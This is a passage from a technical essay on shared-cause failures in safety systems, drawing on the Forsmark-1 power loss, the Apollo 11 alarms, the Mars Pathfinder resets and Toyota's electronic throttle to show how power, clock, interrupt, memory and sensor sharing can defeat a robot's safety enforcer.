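Operators lost video screens and many of the readings and recordings fed from trains A and B. They also had no indication that half of the control rods were fully inserted. The position signals came from the electric screws that back up the rods' fast hydraulic drive, and in two trains those screws had no power. The operators used neutron detector readings to establish that the reactor had shut down. The rod indications returned a minute after power was restored.

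The loss of signals also opened two pressure relief valves. Treating a lost signal as a reason to act was safe for the control rods, but it made the valves release steam that the reactor did not need to lose. Pressure fell from 70 bar to 6 bar within half an hour, and the water level dropped to 1.9 metres above the core before recovering.

An alternative 70 kV supply had connected automatically within the first minute, but only to equipment outside the safety trains. After 22 minutes the operators noticed that this equipment had power and closed the breakers that linked it to trains A and B. KSU says the operators connected the two diesels instead, but the regulators, the task group and the official notice all describe a connection to off-site power.

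The core had adequate cooling throughout. According to KSU, the plant's owner and the regulator jointly judged that serious core damage would have been very probable if all four trains had lost power and operators had been unable to begin correcting the situation within eight hours. The plant had a wide margin, but much of it depended on people working out what had happened.

#### Why nobody found the dependence earlier

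Forsmark originally powered its instruments from motor-generator sets, which tolerate brief voltage changes. In 1993 the plant replaced them with electronic supplies without properly considering the larger surges that the new equipment might face. The task group found that standards commonly assumed that voltage would not exceed 120% of normal, and that one standard required uninterruptible supplies to be tested only up to that level. The plant's safety analysis covered a loss of external power with one train failing, but not with two failing.

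In a second modification, in 2005, the plant installed new protection against low generator frequency but connected its three electrical phases in the wrong order. With the correct connections, the safety equipment would have transferred automatically to the 70 kV supply and would not have needed the diesels. Reisch (2006), in *At Forsmark Multiple Safety Layers were Effective in protecting the reactor*, notes that the plant had tested the new electronic units individually but never together. This criticism is more telling because his article plays down the seriousness of the event.

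Another plant of very similar design had already removed the tachometer's dependence on the uninterruptible supply, and Duchac and Noël think that Forsmark's staff probably did not know. The Olkiluoto plant in Finland had a similar arrangement. Duchac and Noël also searched an international database and found about 120 other electrical disturbances between 1985 and 2008. Losing the small supplies for instruments and controls generally had worse consequences than losing a large power supply alone, which is a reason to examine what powers every sensor and control circuit in a backup system, as well as the system's main source of power. Reporting to the database was voluntary, so the events cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

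#### What the plant changed

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of OECD/NEA Country Regulatory Responses to the Forsmark-1 Event* (2011) lists the conditions for restarting the reactor. The uninterruptible supplies had to withstand 130% of normal voltage, and the diesels had to start and connect without those supplies. The regulator also required clearer displays of electrical status in the control room, better emergency procedures and a check of the backup gas turbine. *Grid Interference on Plant Operation* (Smed, Lamell and colleagues, 2016) reports that engineers moved the tachometers to a direct-current supply. The reactor restarted on 29 September 2006.

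The new 130% limit was still too low. Later simulations showed that rare combinations of faults in the generators' control equipment could produce about 160%. The plant lowered the calculated maximum to 142% by disabling some control functions, and it required safety equipment to withstand that level briefly. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2013) reports that investigations found similar or related weaknesses at other units around the world.

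Removing the tachometer dependence was a clear improvement because it eliminated a known way for one failure to cause another. Raising the voltage limit works only if engineers have correctly predicted the worst surge, and Forsmark's engineers had to revise their prediction within four years. Smed and colleagues, who worked at the plant, wrote a decade after the event, "Obvious faults have been corrected, but the generic problem remains."

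### Shared voltage monitors and power-management chips

The robot's circuit board can have a similar weakness on a smaller scale. A power-management chip takes one input voltage, produces several rails and often monitors them too. It may supply the planner from one rail and the enforcer from another. Both rails may depend on the same internal power source, voltage reference and control logic, even though they look like separate supplies on a diagram. If overheating protection shuts down the whole chip, both processors lose power.

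A shared voltage reference can also prevent the monitor from detecting a fault. Suppose the regulator produces 3.3 V by multiplying a 1.2 V reference by 2.75, and the monitor uses the same reference to set its upper alarm limit 5% above the target, at 3.47 V. If the reference drifts up by 10%, the rail rises to 3.63 V. This should trigger the alarm, but the limit has also risen by 10%, to 3.81 V, so the monitor reports a normal voltage even though both processors may be running outside their permitted voltage range.

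*Applying ISO 26262 to Power Management in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, published in In Compliance Magazine, describes how dependent failure analysis reveals couplings between a voltage regulator and its monitor. The monitor needs its own reference and power source, and stricter designs use two different kinds of reference circuit and compare them. The article finds a similar coupling in the resistors that scale down the output voltage for measurement. If the regulator and monitor share them, a broken resistor can make the regulator produce the wrong voltage and hide the error from the monitor, so each needs its own connection and resistors.

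A separate monitor still needs its limits set in the right order. If its limit for turning off the enforcer's rail is lower than its limit for stopping the drive, a rising voltage could disable the enforcer while the wheels are still turning. Forsmark's inverters and chargers had the same ordering problem. In response to Forsmark, the Spanish regulator required one plant to add overvoltage trips to its battery chargers, and planned to check that these trips would act before the inverters tripped.

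Software may be able to change the voltage as well as be affected by it. Security researchers have shown that software can corrupt computations in a protected part of a processor by changing the processor's voltage, and manufacturers have responded with updates that lock the voltage controls.

Monitors can also fail unnoticed. If the comparator, the circuit that checks the voltage against a limit, sticks in its "no fault" state, the failure has no effect until the voltage crosses that limit. Many power-management chips therefore include a self-test that applies voltages above and below the limit and checks the response. *In Compliance Magazine* notes that this test runs at start-up, so it cannot reveal a comparator that sticks later. For a robot that runs for a month between restarts, the test interval T in the failure calculation is a month.

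## Shared clocks, interrupts and processor time

An enforcer with steady power and correct code can still fail by being late. If it finishes checking a command after the motors have carried it out, its veto has no effect. The delay often comes from something the enforcer shares with the rest of the machine, such as a clock or a processor.

### A clock that stops or drifts

A processor advances one step at each tick of a clock, usually driven by a vibrating quartz crystal. Timers on the same chip often count the same ticks. If the crystal breaks, the processor halts, and so does a watchdog timer that counts those ticks. The watchdog never reaches its timeout, so it never resets the processor.

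The corridor robot's motor drive has the same weakness if it takes its clock signal from the enforcer's board. The drive measures the permission's 150 milliseconds by counting ticks. If the clock stops, the count stops and the permission never expires. The drive's output pins may hold their last state, in which case the design fails open, rather than closed as intended, and current keeps flowing to the motors.

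Drift in the shared clock is harder to detect, because every timer still counts the right number of ticks and no program records an error. If the clock runs at half speed, a permission meant to last 150 milliseconds lasts 300. At its top speed of 3 metres per second, the robot can then travel 90 centimetres unsupervised instead of 45.

The remedy is a watchdog whose clock does not depend on the processor's. Microchip's *Program Counter* describes a small processor with such a watchdog built in. The built-in watchdog protects against a broken crystal, but it still shares a chip and power supply with the processor. Texas Instruments (2024) strongly recommends adding an external watchdog to its microcontrollers, because the clock, reset circuit and power can then all be separate from the processor's. The circuit board has to keep them separate, since connecting the external watchdog to the processor's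 power rail would bring one of the couplings back.

### Interrupts that use up processor time

An interrupt makes a processor leave its current task to serve an event, such as the arrival of a network packet. Interrupts normally take precedence over all ordinary tasks, even those with the highest priority. If interrupts arrive too often, other tasks get too little processor time. Regehr and Duongsaa (2005) call this interrupt overload in *Preventing Interrupt Overload*.

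Regehr (2006), in *Safe and Structured Use of Interrupts in Real-Time and Embedded Software*, gives the basic calculation. The share of the processor that interrupts take, U, is the time each one needs multiplied by the number per second. A task that needs C milliseconds of processor time then takes about

C / (1 − U)

milliseconds to finish.

Suppose the enforcer on a robot arm must complete a check every 10 milliseconds. Each check takes 3 milliseconds of processor time, and each interrupt takes 20 microseconds.

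| Interrupts per second | Share of processor taken | Time to finish a check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3 ms |
| 25,000 | 50% | 6 ms |
| 35,000 | 70% | 10 ms |
| 40,000 | 80% | 15 ms |
| 45,000 | 90% | 30 ms |
| 50,000 | 100% | never |

The first 25,000 interrupts add 3 milliseconds, and the next 15,000 add another 9. An engineer who tested the arm at 25,000 would find 4 milliseconds to spare and might not expect 60% more interrupts to cause a missed deadline. Other programs can also slow the check by competing for memory, so the 3 milliseconds may not be constant.

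At 40,000 interrupts a second, an arm that stops only on command gets the command late. If the arm instead needs a renewed permission to keep moving, it stops when each permission lasts 12 milliseconds, because renewal takes 15, but keeps moving when each lasts 20. If the enforcer also processes its measurements in order, it falls 5 milliseconds further behind with each check, so after a second it is approving movements based on measurements about a third of a second old. Always using the newest measurement prevents this growing delay, but the checks are still too far apart.

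#### How many interrupts to expect

Regehr and Duongsaa list maximum interrupt rates for common sources. A loose wire can produce 500 interrupts a second and a bouncing switch more than 1,000. Ethernet can produce nearly 15,000 at 10 megabits per second and 148,800 at 100 megabits. Normal rates can be far lower. In one of their examples, a 10-megabit network carrying 1,000-byte packets causes at most 1,250 interrupts a second. A faulty device, which may have nothing to do with safety, raises that to nearly 15,000 by sending the shortest possible packets.

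Regehr and Duongsaa demonstrated the effect on a small networked board that played a tone through a speaker. The tone program had the highest priority of any task. At a few hundred packets a second the tone became distorted, and at between 1,500 and 1,600 it stopped and did not resume until the packets stopped arriving. When they limited network interrupts to 15 in every 25 milliseconds, the tone continued even above 10,000 packets a second.

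A limit of this kind lets designers calculate the enforcer's worst case. If the arm's processor accepts no more than 25,000 interrupts a second, a check takes about 6 milliseconds however many packets arrive. The processor ignores interrupts above the limit, so some data is lost. The limit is worthwhile if the lost data is meaningless traffic, but not if the same interrupt also delivers the enforcer's measurements. *Detecting and Mitigating Network Packet Overloads on Real-Time Devices in IoT Systems* (2021) compares four ways of limiting packets. All four helped, and one based on queues processed the most packets while still keeping critical tasks on time.

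Limiting interrupts in hardware takes little extra logic. Regehr and Duongsaa's limiter for one interrupt line added 1.7% to the logic of a simple processor design. Their software limiters run on existing chips but use some processor time.

### The Apollo 11 program alarms

On 20 July 1969, the computer guiding Apollo 11's lunar module reported five overloads during its descent to the Moon. The overloads came from the electrical connections of a radar that the landing did not use.

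The lander needed this rendezvous radar later to find the command module in orbit. Following their checklist, the crew set the radar's control switch to a position that took the radar out of the computer's control during the descent, but the radar's interface remained connected to the computer.

Devices called resolvers represented the antenna's direction as alternating voltages. Interface units converted these to angles by comparing them with a reference voltage, and sent the computer a pulse for each small change in angle. With the switch in the checklist position, one 800-hertz supply fed the resolvers and another provided the reference. The specification required the two supplies to be locked in frequency but did not require them to be in phase, so their peaks could occur at different times. The offset depended on when the computer began sending its synchronising signal, and could differ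 each time the equipment started.

On Apollo 11, the offset was evidently close to the worst case, a quarter or three quarters of a cycle. The resolver voltages then matched no possible angle. The interface units counted up and down almost continuously, at up to 6,400 pulses a second for each of the antenna's two angles. Every pulse took 11.72 microseconds of computer time to update a counter. At the maximum rate, the loss was

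2 × 6,400 × 11.72 µs = 0.15 seconds in every second.

MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969) gives this calculation. The laboratory, which had programmed the computer, sent it to NASA two weeks after the landing. Engineers at Grumman, which built the lander, later found that the units did not always count at full speed. They put the greatest possible loss at about 13%. NASA's *Mission Report* (1971) gives it as more than 10%.

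#### From lost time to alarms

The programmers had required the landing software to tolerate an unexplained loss of about 10% of processor time. Every two seconds, a timer started the software's main job, SERVICER, which handled navigation, guidance and engine commands. A 10% margin left 0.2 seconds spare in each cycle, but a 13% loss took 0.26 seconds, so SERVICER was sometimes still running when the timer started another copy.

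Each copy kept its own working memory until it finished. Every job needed one of the computer's eight small memory areas, and jobs with more complicated mathematics also needed one of five larger ones. When a new job needed an area and none was free, the software displayed an alarm and restarted itself. Code 1202 meant it had run out of small areas, and 1201 meant it had run out of large ones.

The first two alarms came 316 and 356 seconds after engine ignition. Each came within about 12 seconds after Buzz Aldrin called up an extra display, which added to the computer's load. The restarts relieved the overload. They discarded the unfinished copies of SERVICER, resumed the latest one, and dropped the display because the programmers had not marked it as essential.

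The other three alarms came at 552, 578 and 594 seconds. By then the software was also letting the crew choose a different landing site, and essential work alone left a margin of less than 10%. Restarting cleared the backlog but could not reduce the load. Nine seconds after the alarm at 594 seconds, Neil Armstrong took manual control of the lander's attitude, which reduced the computer's load, and there were no more alarms before touchdown.

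#### Why guidance survived

NASA reports that the alarms did not affect the performance of guidance and control. One reason is that SERVICER did navigation first, so the estimates of position and speed were unlikely to suffer when later steps ran late. Restarts preserved those estimates and resumed essential jobs from recorded points. Engineers had designed the restarts mainly for power disturbances and other hardware faults, so their usefulness in an overload was partly luck.

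Adler (1998), one of the programmers, recalls in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* that mission controllers could let the landing continue because MIT had tested restarts extensively. Adler remembers the cause of the alarms as repeated jobs that processed radar data, but the 1969 letter and NASA's report identify it as counter updates, which took computer time without being jobs. Lowering the priority of radar jobs would not have helped, because the computer handled each pulse ahead of every program.

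The overloaded computer was flying the lander, not supervising another controller, so the alarms did not defeat a safety veto. The case shows how an electrical mismatch can use up computing time, and how software can run late even when its calculations are correct. The alarms also distracted the crew. Armstrong said afterwards that they had been clearing alarms when they would normally have been studying the landing site.

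#### What engineers changed

Engineers had seen and documented the phase problem while testing an earlier lander, but nobody corrected it. The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory told NASA that some people had understood the radar interface and many others had known what a 15% loss would do to the landing program, but "These folks never got together on the subject." The laboratory's simulator did not reproduce the false pulses, so its tests could not reveal the overload.

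For later flights, the laboratory changed the software to hold the radar counters at zero whenever the radar was outside the computer's control. Adler and fellow programmer Don Eyles also proposed starting each SERVICER cycle only when the previous one had finished, so that an overload would lengthen the cycle instead of creating a backlog. NASA never flew that version. An enforcer built this way would need a firm upper limit on its cycle length, because a longer cycle would also delay its refusals.

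### Masked interrupts

Programs sometimes mask interrupts, which makes the processor hold them back briefly so that they don't disrupt a delicate operation. If an interrupt starts the enforcer's check or carries its alarm, masking can delay the check or alarm too.

With 25,000 interrupts a second, the arm's enforcer takes 6 milliseconds to finish a check. Suppose another program masks interrupts for 5 milliseconds just as a check is due to begin. The check then finishes 11 milliseconds after its scheduled start and misses its deadline, although it would have met it with either delay alone.

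Masking can also lose signals. According to Regehr, processors typically use a single bit to record that an interrupt is waiting. If the enforcer raises the same alarm twice during a masked period, the processor responds only once. This matters only if the software needs more than one alarm before it stops the machine.

Regehr advises engineers to find the longest time that any code masks interrupts and include it in every deadline calculation. Tests alone are unlikely to reveal the worst case. In one of his examples, five interrupt routines must all reach their peak memory use at once, which happens about once in 300 years on a single device but about once a day across 100,000 devices.

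Linux uses a non-maskable interrupt, which software cannot block, to detect a processor that has stopped responding to other interrupts. *Softlockup detector and hardlockup detector (aka nmi_watchdog)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives the threshold as 10 seconds, during which the corridor robot could travel 30 metres at its top speed. By default, the detector reports the problem and leaves the system locked up, so it is useful for debugging but not for stopping a robot.

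Some computers have no suitable non-maskable signal. Patchew's *doc* (2026), a proposed addition to the Linux documentation, describes an alternative in which each processor checks that a neighbour's timer is still advancing. A stuck processor cannot mask a check that runs on another one. But processors on the same chip often share a clock and power supply, so one fault could stop both the stuck processor's timer and the neighbour that checks it.

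### Priority inversion on Mars Pathfinder

A software lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource. If a low-priority task holds a lock that a high-priority task needs, the high-priority task has to wait. Any medium-priority task can then prolong the wait by interrupting the task that holds the lock. Programmers call this priority inversion.

A scheduling fault repeatedly reset the computer on Mars Pathfinder, a spacecraft that landed on Mars in 1997. Reeves (1997), who led its software team, describes the fault in *What really happend on Mars?*. A low-priority task that handled weather measurements held a lock when medium-priority tasks interrupted it. A higher-priority task, which distributed data from the spacecraft's instruments, needed the same lock and could not finish. Another task checked eight times a second whether this work was complete, and reset the computer when it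 was not. The spacecraft kept the data it had already collected, but the rest of that day's activities were delayed until the next day.

The remedy was priority inheritance, in which a task that holds a lock temporarily takes on the priority of the most important task waiting for the lock. Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky had published the method in 1990, five years before Sha and Rajkumar helped to present the Simplex architecture. Pathfinder's operating system already included it, but the supplier had left it switched off for this kind of lock to improve performance. Reeves's team reproduced the fault on Earth in less than 18 hours and switched the option on remotely. The team had seen the resets before landing but could not reproduce them. Its tests had not covered data rates as high as those the spacecraft achieved on Mars.

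The same thing could happen on the corridor robot if the enforcer and a low-priority logging program shared a lock on the event log. Suppose the logger holds the lock and needs another 0.2 milliseconds to finish, but the planner interrupts it for 40 milliseconds. Without priority inheritance, the enforcer waits 40.2 milliseconds instead of 0.2. Inheritance does not help if the logger crashes while holding the lock, so it is safer for the enforcer to share no locks with less important programs.

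### What different watchdogs can detect

Pathfinder's computer reset itself because one task detected that another had not finished on time. A watchdog makes a similar check from outside the program, and some designs detect more failures than others. Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* compares three designs with separate time bases, using the IEC 61508 grades for diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that a check detects.

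| Watchdog with its own clock | What it adds | What it can miss | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple timeout | Detects a late or missing refresh | A refresh that comes too early | Low |
| Time window | Also detects an early refresh | Steps skipped or run in the wrong order | Medium |
| Timing and sequence checks | Also detects missing or misplaced steps | Plausible but false sensor data | High |

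On the robot arm, a simple watchdog with a 20-millisecond timeout would miss the overload at 40,000 interrupts a second, because it would accept a refresh every 15 milliseconds. A watchdog that accepts refreshes only between 8 and 12 milliseconds after the last one would detect the overload. It would also detect a processor clock running 30% fast, because refreshes would then arrive every 7.7 milliseconds. If the watchdog shared that clock, its window would shrink by the same proportion and the refreshes would still seem on time.

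In a sequence check, each routine leaves a marker when it runs, and the program refreshes the watchdog only if all the markers are in the right order. This check alone doesn't catch a program that completes every step correctly but late. Microchip's *Safety Mechanisms Grouped by Technique References* lists the ratings from the car standard ISO 26262, which are medium for sequence monitoring alone and high for sequence monitoring combined with timing.

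Some watchdogs send the processor a number from which it must calculate the correct reply. A correct reply shows that the processor can still do arithmetic, but not that the enforcer is using recent measurements. To check that too, designers can make the processor refresh the watchdog only if the latest scan is recent enough. Analog Devices, which sells watchdog chips, acknowledges that the standard may not address every design, and that only deliberately inserting faults can confirm the coverage a manufacturer claims.

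A strict time window can cause nuisance resets. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* (In Compliance Magazine) describes an error counter that tolerates a few badly timed refreshes before it resets the processor. If the arm's watchdog waits for three errors, the arm may run for about 30 milliseconds without a timely check. The error count is still useful because a gradual rise may reveal a growing interrupt load before the enforcer consistently misses deadlines.

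The watchdog needs testing too. Microchip's *WDT Windowed Test* checks that the processor resets after a badly timed or missing refresh. Engineers also need to know whether the watchdog stops counting when someone pauses the processor for debugging.

A reset can restart a frozen enforcer, but it does not remove an external overload. If a faulty network device keeps sending 40,000 packets a second, the enforcer restarts and falls behind again, much as Apollo's restarts could not reduce the load late in the descent. After a watchdog reset, the arm should therefore remain stopped until the enforcer has completed several checks on time.

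## Shared memory and shared sensor inputs

The corridor robot's planner and enforcer may share memory chips and a lidar, as well as a power supply and a clock. Sharing the memory and lidar can defeat the veto in three ways. Another component may overwrite the enforcer's data, so the enforcer applies the wrong limit. Heavy memory traffic may delay the enforcer's reads, so its check finishes late. The enforcer may also receive the same wrong lidar measurement as the planner and approve a movement it should refuse.

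### Overwritten data

Suppose the enforcer forbids motion within 50 centimetres of an obstacle, and a bug in the planner's code replaces the stored 50 with a 5. The robot may then drive to within 5 centimetres of a person, even though the enforcer's code is still correct and every renewal is on time.

Many processors have a memory protection unit or a memory management unit to prevent this. The unit checks every address a program tries to use against a list of the memory areas that program may access. If the planner's code tries to write to the enforcer's area, the unit blocks the write and reports an error.

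This protection covers only programs running on the processor. Other devices can write to memory without going through the processor, which is called direct memory access (DMA). For example, driver software gives a camera's interface a memory address, and the interface writes each frame there itself, so the processor doesn't have to spend time copying millions of bytes a second. Network adapters and graphics processors (GPUs) work in a similar way.

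Suppose the driver reserves space for frames of 1,280 by 720 pixels at two bytes each, or about 1.8 million bytes per frame. A software update switches the camera to 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, which takes 4.1 million bytes, but nobody enlarges the reserved space. Each frame now runs 2.3 million bytes past the end of that space. If the enforcer's data are stored there, the camera overwrites them 30 times a second. The processor's memory protection does not block this, because no program on the processor performed the write.

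An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) applies the same kind of check to devices. It sits between them and the memory and holds a table of the addresses each device may use. If the camera's entries list only its reserved space, the IOMMU blocks the part of the oversized frame that falls outside that space and reports a fault.

An IOMMU protects the enforcer's memory only if its tables are correct. If the planner's operating system can edit them, a fault in that system can reopen the enforcer's memory to the camera. The tables also set access in fixed blocks, commonly of 4,096 bytes, so the camera can still reach any enforcer data that shares a block with the end of the camera's space. Nor does an IOMMU control when a device writes to its own area. If the lidar writes a new scan while the enforcer is reading the old one, the enforcer may combine parts of both.

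The enforcer can also check its data before using it. *Dependable and Safety-Critical Systems*, a set of university lecture slides, suggests storing each important value with a copy, a checksum or its complement, in which every binary digit is reversed. An eight-digit binary value and its complement always add up to 255, so the complement of 50 is 205. If a stray write changes the 50 to a 5, the sum is 210, and the enforcer can withhold permission. The check misses the error if faulty code stores a 5 with its correct complement. Error-correcting memory repairs digits that change on their own, but it doesn't catch stray writes because it calculates new check digits for every write.

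Stray writes can also change how the hardware works, because programs access many device settings as if they were memory addresses. The slides list faults in which software disables a sensor's converter or slows the processor's clock this way, and suggest periodically restoring the correct settings. Researchers have shown that activity in one part of a densely packed memory chip can disturb data stored nearby. Manufacturers have responded by refreshing vulnerable cells more often and adding error correction.

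### Waiting for memory

Other components can slow the enforcer's access to its data even if they cannot change the data. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory that several cores often share. When the planner reads a large neural network, the network's data can push the enforcer's data out of the cache, so the enforcer's next check has to fetch it from main memory, which is much slower. That request travels over a bus that also serves cameras and the GPU, then waits in a queue at the memory controller, where the GPU may already have thousands of requests.

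A check that computes for C milliseconds and waits for memory for M milliseconds takes

C + kM

milliseconds when every wait becomes k times as long. Suppose the enforcer's check takes 2 milliseconds on an otherwise idle board, of which 1.5 is waiting, and its deadline is 5 milliseconds. If the waiting grows sixfold, the check takes 0.5 + 6 × 1.5 = 9.5 milliseconds. A different check, which also takes 2 milliseconds but spends only 0.5 of it waiting, would still meet the deadline.

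| Growth in waiting (k) | Check that waits 1.5 ms | Check that waits 0.5 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 ms | 2.0 ms |
| 2 | 3.5 ms | 2.5 ms |
| 3 | 5.0 ms | 3.0 ms |
| 6 | 9.5 ms | 4.5 ms |

A timing test on an idle board would give the same result for both checks. Giving the enforcer its own processor core, or the highest priority, does not solve the problem, because the core itself is waiting for data. This is one reason aviation has separate certification guidance for multicore processors.

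A short permission would expire before the 9.5-millisecond check finished, and the machine would stop, as with the overloaded robot arm. Extending the permission to prevent these nuisance stops would only hide the missed deadlines.

### Measured slowdowns

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Ripple*, measured this effect on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small AI computer whose 20 processor cores and GPU share 128 gigabytes of memory. The memory can deliver 273 gigabytes a second, the same as on Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's computer for robots. The researchers ran four tasks on the processor cores, including mapping nearby obstacles and estimating distances from two cameras. When a language model generated text on the GPU, the tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long. On a server whose GPU had its own memory, the same test caused no slowdown.

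A typical robot task in the study moves at most 1.6 gigabytes per run, while a mid-sized language model reads about 15 gigabytes to produce one token, a word or part of one. Cutting the GPU from 48 processing units to 8 barely helped the robot tasks. The computer also lacks two tools common on servers: counters that measure each program's memory traffic and a way to limit that traffic.

Zhang and Ma tried using a standard pause command to stop the language model's GPU work whenever a robot task was running, but the deadline miss rate was still 84.8%. The command takes effect only after the model finishes its current pass, which takes about 70 milliseconds for one token and 285 for one camera image. The robot tasks had deadlines of 45 to 70 milliseconds.

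Their own scheduler, Ripple, divides each pass into smaller pieces, usually single layers of the model, and calculates how much GPU traffic each robot task can tolerate:

allowance = (D − a) / κ

- D is the task's deadline, and a is a cautious estimate of the time it needs without GPU traffic, both in milliseconds.
- κ is the delay that each gigabyte of GPU traffic adds, in milliseconds. The scheduler updates it from the times at which earlier runs finished.

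For example, a task with a 60-millisecond deadline that needs 40 milliseconds has 20 to spare. If each gigabyte adds 4 milliseconds, the allowance is 5 gigabytes, or about a third of what one token needs. The scheduler releases the allowance gradually and holds back further GPU work once the allowance is used up.

With this limit, every robot task met the target of missing at most 2% of its deadlines, at every deadline setting the researchers tried. When they added two other memory-intensive programs, one task missed about 1% of its deadlines or fewer, compared with more than 60% when they stopped updating the estimates. How much the limit hindered the language model depended on the deadlines. With the longest deadlines, the GPU was idle only 5% of the time.

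A 2% miss rate may be acceptable for a map of obstacles, but it is high for a veto. Most of these tasks ran ten times a second, so a 2% miss rate allows each one to miss a deadline every five seconds on average. If each miss let a permission lapse, the robot would be barely usable. Ripple is also software on the same computer, and a GPU cannot interrupt work it has already started. An enforcer that met its deadlines only because Ripple was running would depend on Ripple too.

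Sensors can also delay the AI model. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey, reports that image processors and USB controllers on the Jetson AGX Orin, an earlier NVIDIA computer for robots, compete with the GPU for memory through DMA. Under realistic sensor load, it reports, neural networks that control robots can fall from about 30 decisions a second to between 6 and 12. The time between decisions would then grow from 33 milliseconds to as much as 167. An IOMMU would not prevent this, because it limits where a camera can write, not how much.

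Where a processor does count memory events, software can limit memory traffic directly. *ROSGuard* (2025) does this for robot programs on the Jetson AGX Orin, whose 12 cores form three groups of four, each with a shared 2-megabyte cache. It estimates a program's traffic by multiplying the number of cache events by 64 bytes, the amount the cache moves at a time. One million events in 10 milliseconds would be about 6,100 megabytes a second. The study's synthetic test programs work through 2 megabytes of data, enough to fill a group's shared cache, so they are a severe test for any program on a neighbouring core.

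A limit on traffic doesn't stop one program from pushing another's data out of a shared cache. Abella, Cazorla and colleagues (2023), in *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains*, therefore propose rules for sharing the cache, along with quotas for other shared resources. If such settings cannot prevent interference, they propose monitoring the traffic and briefly stalling the program responsible. For an enforcer, a preventive limit is better, because several checks may be late before a monitor detects the problem.

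### Two computers, one measurement

In the glass door example, one wrong lidar reading misled both the planner and the enforcer. Comparing the results of two computers would not reveal such an error. The lecture slides give the example of an oven whose two computers share one temperature sensor. If the sensor fails, both computers produce the same wrong result.

A second sensor removes that weakness but may leave others, because both signals can pass through the same component on their way to the computers. Suppose the corridor robot has two analogue distance sensors, each of which outputs 1 volt per metre. A single analogue-to-digital converter turns both voltages into numbers by comparing them with a 5-volt reference. If the reference falls to 4 volts, every reading rises by a quarter. An obstacle 1.6 metres away appears to be 2 metres away in both readings, so the enforcer cannot detect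 the error by comparing them.

For the oven, the slides suggest a separate safety device, a metal switch that bends as it heats up and cuts the power above a set temperature. It uses neither the computers' sensor nor their converter. Separate sensors can still interfere with each other. Engineers feared such interference between the two radar systems on the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

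### Toyota's electronic throttle

In 2002, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the Camry's accelerator pedal and its engine with an electronic one. Two sensors measure the pedal's position, and a motor opens the throttle, which controls the engine's air supply and therefore its power. After drivers complained that their cars accelerated on their own, the US road safety regulator asked NASA to find out whether the electronics could be the cause. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) concentrates on the 2005 Camry.

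The engine computer contains a main processor, which calculates how far to open the throttle, and a monitor processor, which can cut power to the throttle motor. As in a permission loop, the motor has power only while both processors are working. When the motor loses power, springs return the throttle valve to slightly above idle. According to NASA, each processor has its own oscillator and watchdog, and each pedal sensor has its own power and return wires.

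#### What the two processors shared

The monitor chip receives both pedal signals, converts them to numbers, and sends them to the main processor over a serial link that uses DMA. The link delivers new data every 8 milliseconds, but it does not check the data and cannot retry a failed transfer. The monitor does not repeat the main processor's calculations or run diagnostics on the raw sensor values.

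*Toyotas killer firmware*, an article in the electronics magazine EDN, calls the converter a single point of failure because it supplies both processors. NASA describes the hardware slightly differently, with two converters on the monitor chip and a third in the main processor. The criticism still has merit, since both pedal signals pass through one chip.

Toyota's designers provided some protection against shared errors. The second pedal signal is normally 0.8 volts higher than the first. If a short circuit makes the two equal, the main processor reports a fault and limits the throttle. But if a fault raises both signals and roughly preserves the difference, they look like the signals produced when a driver presses the pedal.

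A backup function cuts the fuel above 2,500 revolutions per minute if either of two pedal signals shows that the driver has released the pedal. It can control the engine even if the throttle valve sticks open. But the throttle relies on the same two signals, so the backup would fail if both falsely showed a pressed pedal.

NASA showed that one disturbance could affect both pedal position signals. When engineers injected electrical noise into both on a car in neutral, the engine reached 5,000 revolutions per minute. The effect was strongest at 500 hertz, the rate at which the computer samples the signals. Noise very close to the sampling rate can look like a slow change in pedal position. At 502 hertz, for example, the samples would trace a wave that repeats only twice a second. The engine speed fell when the noise stopped, and NASA found no source inside the car strong enough at that frequency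 to open the throttle.

#### What NASA concluded

NASA identified two hypothetical ways for the electronics to open the throttle wide without recording a fault.

Two electrical faults could together imitate a pressed accelerator pedal. In a pedal from a car whose owner had complained, NASA found a tin whisker, a hair-like metal crystal, that partly connected the pedal's two signals. This could have been one of the two faults, but the other would have needed a resistance within a narrow range. Six other cars whose owners had complained showed no sign of the necessary connections, and warranty records did not show the pattern of faults that NASA would have expected.

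The other was a software malfunction in the main processor. It would have had to open the throttle while the processor kept fuel and ignition working, refreshed its watchdog and communicated normally with the monitor. NASA examined more than 280,000 lines of code and found no such defect.

The report says the tests did not show the electronics to be a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers had described, but that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". The US Department of Transportation was less cautious in its press release, which Quality Digest reprinted as *Results from NHTSA-NASA Study of Toyota Acceleration Problem* (2011). The department announced that there were no electronic flaws capable of producing high-speed unintended acceleration.

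#### What experts claimed in court

In 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard a case about a 2007 Camry crash that injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger. After the verdict, Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, wrote that his team had found the malfunction NASA had looked for and that no fail-safe reliably detected it. His statement appears in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013).

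Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy, lists the experts' main criticisms, including corrupted memory and tasks that could stop running and disable the fail-safes. EDN reports that fail-safe code in the monitor relied on a task in the main processor. If so, one stopped task could disable both a function and its check, which would be a cascading failure.

Parts of NASA's description make this plausible. The task that refreshed the watchdog had the lowest priority, so an overload would delay the refresh, but a single stopped task might not. Any watchdog has this weakness if its refresh does not depend on the safety task. Toyota also stored only some variables with their complements, as in the stopping-distance example. NASA could not demonstrate that software had corrupted any data.

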